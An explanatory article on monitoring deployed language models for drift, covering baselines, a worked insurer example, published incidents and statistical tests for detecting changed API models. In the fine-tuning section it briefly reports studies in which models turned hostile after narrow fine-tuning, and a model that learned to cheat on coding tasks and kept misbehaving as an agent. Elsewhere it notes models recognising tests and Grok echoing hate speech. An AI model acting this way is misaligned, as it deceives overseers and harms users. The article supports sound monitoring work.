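# Continuous monitoring of deployed language models: drift detection, periodic review and the record that is meant to earn trust

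## What it means to monitor a language model in use

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use such models to answer customers, draft documents and write software. Monitoring a model means measuring it after release, continuously or at intervals, to see whether it still works as intended. Tests before release are not enough, because a model that did well in January may by June face different questions, run on altered software, or have been replaced by a newer version at the same address.

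The provider is the organisation that develops a model or serves it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or work. The deployer's software sends each request to an endpoint, the named address of the hosted model, and receives text in return. Deployers often have no copy of the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams running agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose inner workings stay with the provider, and 14 used a model without training it further.

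### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical insurer runs a customer assistant that handles one million conversations a month. It pays a provider for access to a model and has added a system prompt, a search step, tools and filters. The system prompt, which customers do not see, contains standing instructions to answer only from the insurer's documents and leave claims decisions to staff. The search step finds relevant passages of the policy wording and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The tools let the model look up a customer's policy or the state of a claim. The filters check text on its way in or out, for instance for personal data. The insurer built the assistant because its contracts are long and full of legal terms, and customers have to make sense of them alone. The same problem motivated *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented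 Generation System* (2026), a study of a similar assistant for Quebec insurance contracts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows one request through such an assistant at an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater) and what the status of claim 4471 is. The software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to search policy documents and claims notes. It then ranks the results, favouring passages that are recent, well written and in a widely used language, so a circular in Telugu ranks below one in English. The software adds the top passages to the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the model writes its answer from all of this text. A passage may also contain text that reads as an instruction, which the model cannot tell apart from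 plain information.

Most of these steps can go wrong even when the model stays the same. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted what is worth monitoring into five layers: the preparation of data, the path from input to model output, the agent logic that plans and calls tools, the servers, and the application with its business results. Most of the monitoring they found covers the model's input and output. None of the sources covered the whole system.

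### Who can observe what

The provider can see its servers, its software versions and the total traffic from all its customers. It usually does not know what counts as a correct answer about a particular home-insurance policy, and it may not be free to read the conversations. Anthropic faced this limit in 2025 while looking for the cause of poor answers from its Claude models. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

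The deployer can log the question, the version of the system prompt, the passages that the search returned, each use of a tool, and the answer. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes the log of an assistant that answers questions about companies. For every answer, the software records which company it selected, whether each source was live, a local copy, a fallback or an error, which claims it drew on, and the results of checks on the finished text for leaks, links, language and delay. Users see links to the sources and labels for their freshness, while only internal reviewers see the raw trace. A deployer cannot log what happens inside the endpoint, so it can see a change there only as different answers.

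A user sees a single conversation, but knows what the question meant and later learns what came of the answer. Learning the outcome can take months. Pan and colleagues found that teams building insurance agents learned of errors only later, through consequences such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

An outside tester, such as a researcher or journalist with an ordinary account, can put questions to the system and read the replies. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance from its reliability engineers, calls this black-box monitoring, which tests behaviour as a user would see it. White-box monitoring relies on internal data such as logs. Without access to those logs, the outside tester can ask the same hundred questions every week for a year but cannot learn what the insurer's customers ask.

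### Monitoring and its neighbours

Definitions of monitoring differ in breadth. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Naveed and colleagues add that people collect and analyse data from the running system to determine whether it continues to operate as expected. This purpose requires someone to record the expected behaviour as measurements, which form the baseline. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends recording the spread of a model's answers under fixed conditions so that later spreads can be compared with it.

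Testing before release uses questions that the testers chose, in conditions they control. It cannot include future customers, and some models recognise when they are being tested. Monitoring also has to make up for limited testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions.

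A guardrail is a check that runs while the system handles a request, and it can block, change or escalate that request. Monitoring looks across many requests, mostly after they have been handled, and does not block any by itself. Each can inform the other. For example, a sudden rise in blocked requests is a monitoring signal.

Auditing is harder to distinguish from monitoring. In an audit, as the word is ordinarily used, someone independent checks a system against stated criteria as of a given date and may issue a certificate. Monitoring continues after that date, and the organisation that runs the system usually does it. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list this among their open questions. In practice, an auditor can use monitoring data as evidence and can also assess whether the monitoring is adequate.

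### Fast, error-free and wrong

Ordinary software monitoring checks whether a service is up. Google's engineers recommend measuring four things above all others, which are latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the system is). They also warn that a web server can return the code 200, which signals success, with the wrong content, and that only end-to-end tests will catch this. A language model can return wrong content as a fluent paragraph, and the four measurements don't distinguish it from a correct one. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures.

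Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, went through a series of them in the spring of 2026. Users complained that it had become less capable, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen.
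- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and the quality of code suffered.

The endpoint that other companies use was unaffected throughout. On a chart of response times, the first of these changes would have looked like an improvement. The caching bug did affect operations by making requests take more computation to process, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. But it had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The company's evaluations at first reproduced none of the problems. Only a broader set, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop caused by the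 system prompt line.

In August and September 2025, the fault was on the provider's side. Anthropic's servers sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic. Users still got answers, but worse ones, and a user whose request had gone to the wrong machine was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic's evaluations missed the fault, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A deployer using that endpoint would have had only the answers as evidence of the problem.

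In both episodes, users noticed first. Both accounts come from a single provider, so they show that this happens but not how often. Research at Microsoft, cited in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), suggests that many deployers would be slow to notice. It drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, and found that many teams had no effective way to evaluate such models "beyond basic health checks". Deployers also cannot simply buy a proven remedy. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use.

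### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

The NIST report, AI 800-4, was published in March 2026 and written by current or former staff of the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, which they compared with lists from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people, including model hosts, deployers, evaluators and academics. The report gives totals of about 200 outside experts and over 250 attendees, but the three workshop figures add up to 216. The staff used participants' suggestions and the papers' reference lists to expand the literature to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

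Six categories came out of this. The examples in the table apply them to the insurer.

| Category | What it asks | Example at the insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that agree with the policy wording in force |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed requests at the endpoint |
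| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often customers repeat a question or give up and telephone |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's claim details |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether answers carry the disclosures that regulators require |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers who read poorly lose valid claims more often |

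The categories overlap. For example, an answer that contradicts the policy is a functionality failure and may later become a compliance failure. Compared with the papers, workshop participants talked proportionally more about human factors and less about security.

The paper presents its list of difficulties as its main contribution. Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. They were often unsure what to measure and how to respond to an anomaly once they had found one. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but each has its own criteria. Part of this may be unavoidable, since a useful measure for an insurer (agreement with the wording in force) is of no use to a company that sells a coding assistant. For functionality in particular, participants lacked reliable reference answers and had trouble setting baselines and deciding how large a deviation should trigger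 action.

Developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it, and deployers cannot inspect how the models work. Some employers do not know which systems their staff use, because people use personal accounts. Privacy makes monitoring harder, since the logs that would reveal a fault are full of personal data. Companies may be unable to share these logs legally without consent, and removing names does not always make them anonymous, because timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify someone.

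Participants also named the costs of computing, human reviewers and hiring people with the right skills, and suggested that some organisations skip monitoring because of them. The rewards for monitoring are weak. One participant pointed out that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it as an extra feature. Others saw little incentive to report incidents and commercial reasons to keep quiet about them.

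All of this is testimony from workshops held in spring 2025, before most of the models now in use existed. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, and nobody measured how common each difficulty is. The list of difficulties is still useful, and the two Anthropic episodes confirm several of them, including privacy.

### One wrong answer, from log to record

On Monday, the insurer's staff update the assistant's document collection and mistakenly restore last year's home-insurance wording alongside this year's. On Tuesday, a customer asks whether the policy covers damage from a pipe that leaked slowly inside a wall. The search step returns last year's wording, which covered slow leaks, although this year's excludes them. The assistant answers yes within two seconds, and the system records a success code.

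The log entry contains the time, the model name that the endpoint returned, the version of the system prompt, the title and date of each retrieved passage, the filter results and the answer. No filter flagged the answer, and a guardrail that compared it with the retrieved passage would not have flagged it either, because the two agree.

Each day the insurer's software draws 1,000 conversations at random from about 33,000, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) compares each one with the wording in force. In the baseline month, about 20 in every 1,000 contradicted it. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the insurer set its alert at 35, more than three standard deviations above 20. On Tuesday the count is 48, which triggers the alert.

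The customer with the leaking pipe had only a 3% chance of being in that sample. The rise in the failure rate sets off the alert. If the judge model grades reliably, 28 extra failures per 1,000 means roughly 930 additional wrong answers across the day.

On Wednesday morning a claims specialist and an engineer review the 48 conversations. They sort them by retrieved passage and find that the old wording accounts for most of the increase. They remove it and rerun a fixed set of test questions. Because the log covers every conversation, not just the sample, they can also find everyone who received an answer from the old wording, including the customer with the pipe, and they decide to write to all of them. *MATRI* (2026) describes a similar weekly review of conversations with a maternal health assistant. Reviewers set aside greetings and duplicates, looked for missed emergencies, needless escalations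 and failed searches, and recorded recurring patterns with examples and recommended changes. They were looking for new kinds of failure and did not treat the results as an estimate of the overall error rate.

The insurer's reviewers then add "assistant answers from a superseded policy wording" to the risk register, the list of things that could go wrong. The entry lists the problem's estimated likelihood and cost, and the manager now responsible for it. It also describes a new control, an automatic check that every document in the collection is in force. The threshold for action is a single expired document.

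The due-diligence record contains dated evidence of the whole episode: the log extracts, the alert and its threshold, the reviewers' names and decision, the repeat test, the letters to customers and the register entry. It also shows that the old wording was live for about a day and a half.

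## What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change from an established baseline in what a system receives, how it behaves or how well it serves its purpose. The insurer's assistant drifted when it began answering from last year's policy wording and its error rate more than doubled, although nobody had changed the language model. A definition limited to changes in the model would exclude this case.

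### Inputs, outputs and correct answers

Call the customer's input X and the assistant's output Y. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of question arrives. P(Y|X) is the distribution of outputs for a given input: if the same question came in a thousand times, how often each answer would go out. Neither of them determines which answers are correct. For that, let c(x, y) equal 1 if y is a correct answer to question x on the day in question, and 0 if it is not. The share of correct answers is then

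accuracy = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) c(x, y)

and any of the three terms can change while the other two stay the same.

Suppose 80% of the insurer's questions are simple and the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 20% concern water damage and it gets 6% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, the baseline of 20 in 1,000.

| What changes | Example | New error rate |
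| --- | --- | --- |
| The questions | After a storm, half of all questions concern water damage | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5% |
| The answers to a given question | Staff restore last year's wording by mistake, and 20% of answers about water damage are now wrong | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% |
| Which answers are correct | A new contract excludes slow leaks, the subject of a tenth of water-damage questions, and nobody updates the assistant | 0.8 × 1% + 0.18 × 6% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3.9% |

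The storm alone raises the insurer's error rate to the alert threshold of 35 in 1,000, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. The insurer therefore can't tell from the error rate which term has changed. Repeating a fixed set of questions would expose the restored wording, because the answers would differ from last week's. It would expose the new contract only if someone had also updated the answer key, because the assistant's answers would be the same as before.

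Here Y is what the system produces, so a change in P(Y|X) means that the system has changed. In older work on machine learning, Y usually stands for the correct label, and a change in P(Y|X), often called concept drift, means that the world has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the traditional idea is too narrow for language models, since the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy can all shift as well. Xie also treats each answer as depending on the whole history of the interaction, so in a chat X is everything said so far, not just the latest message.

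### Random variation is not drift

Two identical requests often get different answers from an unchanged service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, the software usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model computes. Second, those probabilities vary, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

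They consider a service unchanged if P = Q for every prompt, where P and Q are the distributions of responses at two times. A single new answer doesn't show that the service has changed, because the same distribution can produce different answers. In practice only samples are available, so a sensible baseline for judging a difference is how much two samples from the same version differ.

The word "lasting" in the definition also excludes an odd answer that disappears on the next attempt. A change doesn't have to be permanent to count, so a fault that affects every request for 16 hours until someone fixes it is drift.

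### The parts around the model

P(Y|X) describes the whole assistant, and in full it is P(Y|X; θ, s, D, T, h), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), s for the system prompt, D for the documents available to the search step, T for the tools and h for the serving software and hardware. A change in any of these can change the answers. Chauvin and colleagues list new server software, further training, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, lighter models at busy times and backdoors planted by an attacker as possible causes at the provider's end. They do not try to tell the causes apart, arguing that any systematic difference can break an application. A deployer eventually needs to tell them apart, because it controls s, D and T but can only report problems with θ and h to the provider.

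This list leaves out the grader because it affects the measurement, not the answers. If the insurer replaces its judge model, the reported error rate may go from 20 to 30 in 1,000 even though no answer has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that an imperfect judge can still detect drift unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots, because biases that are the same before and after cancel in the comparison. The insurer could keep its old answers and have the new judge grade those too.

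### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of drift in language models is now historical. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. They kept the default system prompt and set the randomness of the output close to its minimum. The GPT-4 results for seven of the eight tasks were as follows.

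| Task | What counted | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? (1,000 numbers) | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle (500 questions) | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems (50) | Code passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
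| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match with the reference answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the remaining task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. On other tasks, GPT-3.5's performance often changed in the opposite direction to GPT-4's. Its accuracy on primes, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

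Much of this was due to how the models followed instructions. The prime-number prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 supplied it in March, in answers averaging 638 characters, but its June answers averaged 3.9 characters, little more than a bracketed "No". The programming prompt asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks that stopped the code from running. The Wikipedia task went wrong in March for a similar reason. In one example the researchers show, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not give it in the format the surrounding software required, so the software returned an error.

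### Changed behaviour or lost ability

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) objected that the paper did not show GPT-4 was getting worse, though many readers had taken it as proof. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does under a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Providers then adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat often. We should therefore expect behaviour to vary a good deal while capabilities stay roughly constant.

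Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence came from the prime-number test. The paper's first version asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that neither version was testing for primes and that only the default guess had changed. Even in its long answers, the March version tended to list the divisors to check and then give a result without doing any division.

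The table above comes from a later version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% on this balanced set only weakly answers the objection. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, scoring 83.7%, close to GPT-4's 84.0% in March. (Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.) The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50%. The whole drop could therefore occur even if neither version could test for primes and they differed only in what they answered when unsure. The test can't show whether the March version used a last-digit rule, though Chen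 and colleagues read eight of its answers closely and thought the logic mostly sound.

The programming result supports the objection even more directly. After Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks, 52% of GPT-4's programs from March passed the tests, compared with 70% of those from June. The model had become better at the task, but the success rate would have fallen to 10% in a product that ran its code unedited.

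"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" matters for monitoring because it found that P(Y|X), the distribution of a model's answers to a given prompt, changed by much more than chance. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June). Narayanan and Kapoor accept this finding and say that it makes reliable products hard to build, since a prompt that worked in March may need rewriting by June. The study's evidence does not support the claim of a general decline. It also does not show that OpenAI altered a model in secret, because it compared two versions that OpenAI sold as different. A developer who had chosen the March version could keep it, but only for some months before OpenAI withdrew it.

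### One model name, two months apart

Repeat tests vary in how much change they find. ChatLog, an earlier project that Chen and colleagues cite, tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger shift in repeat tests of gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it can change while a deployer's code stays the same.

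The test measures how a chatbot responds to people who are becoming delusional. Each conversation starts from one of 14 opening messages, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies or a sense that the elevators respond to one's thoughts. Another model, Kimi K2, plays a suggestible user for 20 turns. A grader, in this comparison a fixed version of GPT-5, checks the replies for four good behaviours (pushing back, calming things down, moving to a safer subject, suggesting help) and four bad ones (increasing the drama, reinforcing the delusion, flattery, harmful advice). It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

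SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the opening messages, tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model came out. Bad behaviours outweighed good ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 conversations in early October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by a similar order of magnitude. Two research assistants who graded the October conversations by hand found a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the good behaviours. Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and different people ran the two rounds. But the older GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal.

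An update by OpenAI is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that on 3 October the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On OpenAI's test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models were handling badly, so the low starting figure is not typical of ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the training taught the model to calm conversations down and direct people to professional help, and both behaviours count as good in the benchmark. Neither OpenAI nor Kirgis and colleagues propose this explanation, and the second round, dated only to "early October", may have come before the update.

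Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the model can differ the next day. They tested a model name whose underlying version is meant to change, and many providers also offer fixed versions. Their finding does apply to any deployer who builds on a changing version and relies on tests from the month of launch.

They also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, which OpenAI's documentation suggests should behave alike. For GPT-4o, the strength-weighted total of bad behaviours was 12.7 per reply through the API and 7.4 on the website. The model weights may well have been identical, but the website can add its own system prompt, filters and routing between models. A baseline recorded on one may therefore be wrong for the other.

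### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Its behaviour changed abruptly at least twice in 2025, and both times xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a round-the-clock team to catch what its automated systems missed. The same article reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

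In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, to software that feeds the bot, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible and identified three, which Willison (2025) quotes. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these instructions led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

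In the notation above, s changed and θ did not. Comparing the weights before and after would have shown no difference, and a developer using xAI's model without the bot's instructions would probably not have noticed a change either. This account relies on xAI's word, since only xAI can inspect the whole system. The published history of Grok's prompts was not much help, because Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from it, and xAI was updating it by hand.

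### Side effects of fine-tuning

Deployers who train a model further and providers who adjust their own models face a subtler kind of drift. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions.

Kaplan summarises the evidence that fine-tuning can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Turner and colleagues got the same kind of effect by training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training.

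It happens because a model uses the same weights for every task. Training on each example adjusts the weights to make the desired answer more likely, which can also change the model's other answers. Insecure code could become more likely because the model acquires a narrow habit of writing it, or because a broad tendency to act against the user's interests grows stronger. If the training data contain only code, nothing in them penalises the broad change. One of Betley and colleagues' experiments suggests that the broad change occurred. When they presented the same insecure code as serving an educational purpose, the effect on unrelated questions was small. Researchers still disagree about the details, and Kaplan favours the view that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training rather than teaching anything new.

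The size of the effect varies widely. Dickson, also in Kaplan's summary, fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found harmful answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the fine-tuning. That is about seven harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 instead of one. A deployer who checked only the task it had trained for would see none of them. Testing in only one format can also miss misbehavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, its chat answers looked fine, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

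### Four harder cases

If a provider replaces a model with a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely and is cheaper to run, the change counts as drift when the answers differ by more than chance, even if the average score stays the same. On the medical exam in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's score fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. As many as 14% of the questions could therefore have gone from right to wrong, with almost as many going the other way, though some of these changes would have been random. A deployer whose customers mostly ask the kinds of questions the model newly gets wrong would see worse results despite the steady average.

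An unchanged model whose facts have gone stale correctly passes the P = Q test, because its answers have the same distribution as before. But a customer who asks about slow leaks under the new contract gets a wrong answer, so the service has drifted. This is why the definition includes how well a system serves its purpose, and why no test of the endpoint is enough by itself.

An announced upgrade also counts as drift. The announcement gives deployers a chance to prepare, but they still need to record a new baseline because the old one describes a system that no longer exists. Drift doesn't have to be for the worse. OpenAI's October update greatly improved replies to people in distress, but the model's accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. A deployer who runs a crisis line and one who runs a reference desk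 could reasonably disagree about whether the update was an improvement.

Some changes please users but do harm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost the rapport they had built up. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Kirgis and colleagues measured about three times as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 on the website, so by that measure the return to GPT-4o was a change for the worse. Their conversations were simulated, so they don't show how many real people were harmed, but they do show that satisfaction and safety can move in opposite directions. A deployer who tracked only satisfaction would have recorded the switch to GPT-5 as a deterioration.

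The widely circulated statistic that 91% of machine-learning models drift probably goes back to a 2022 paper by Vela and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, which studied conventional prediction models, not language models. Such a percentage means very little without a baseline, a period and a minimum size of change. Under a strict reading of P = Q, replacing a server's chips can count as a change, so nearly every hosted model would drift sooner or later. If drift requires a five-point fall in accuracy, GPT-4's 4.2-point drop on the medical exam would not qualify.

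## Checking whether the model behind an API has changed

When an assistant starts answering differently, its deployer can find out whether the cause is behind the API endpoint. The deployer sends fixed prompts straight to the endpoint, without its own system prompt, search step or tools, and compares the replies with ones it saved earlier.

The most detailed version label available changes too often to show whether a model has changed. OpenAI's API can return a code with each reply, called the system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced the reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even the dated versions, which developers treat as fixed, returned up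 to 163. A code may change because the provider has moved the model to other hardware, which may not affect the answers. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

The tester therefore has to compare the replies themselves. The null hypothesis is that P, the distribution of replies at baseline, equals Q, the distribution today. A statistical test computes a p-value from the two sets of replies, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if P = Q. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 1%, and this level is also the false alarm rate when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes it catches.

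### Log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls randomness. Lowering it makes the software choose the top-scoring token more often. A log probability is the natural logarithm of P(i) at T = 1, so a probability of 0.6 becomes −0.51. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply. These log probabilities are far more informative than the reply alone, which shows only the token the software drew.

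Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, even when the model hasn't changed. In much of the software, the size of a batch affects the order in which numbers are added, and because each addition is rounded, the order can change the total. A test that required an exact match would therefore often raise false alarms.

### Log-probability tracking, step by step

Chauvin and colleagues treat each log probability as a random draw and test whether its distribution has shifted:

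1. Send the prompt "x" N times at baseline and N times today. Each time, request a single token of output and its log probabilities.
2. List every token that appears in any of the replies. If a token is missing from one reply's list, fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token i, average the log probabilities at baseline (āᵢ) and today (b̄ᵢ).
4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
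5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce an S this large.

Here is an invented example with four requests on each date and only two tokens.

| Token | Baseline | Mean | Today | Mean | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.57 | −0.59 | 0.08 |
| "The" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.14, −1.16, −1.13, −1.17 | −1.15 | 0.05 |

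S is (0.08 + 0.05)/2 = 0.065. If nothing has changed, "baseline" and "today" are arbitrary labels on eight draws from the same distribution, and any other way of dividing the eight requests into two groups of four was just as likely. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the actual one and the same one with the labels swapped give an S of 0.065 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level but not at 1%.

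Four requests per date are too few for any result to reach the 1% significance level. Ten requests per date give 184,756 possible divisions, and the software tries a random selection of them. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful because nobody outside the provider knows it.

### Comparing whole answers

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of answers instead, so it works on any endpoint. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and the same number from a reference. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can also be a copy that the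 tester runs, so the tester can check the endpoint on the first day of monitoring.

The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the endpoint) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose two reference answers share a token at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers also share 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer share only 9. Before scaling, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling answers between the two sets gives a p-value, as before. This kind of distance is called maximum mean discrepancy.

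In simulations at the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). It was much weaker at telling apart two common levels of numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

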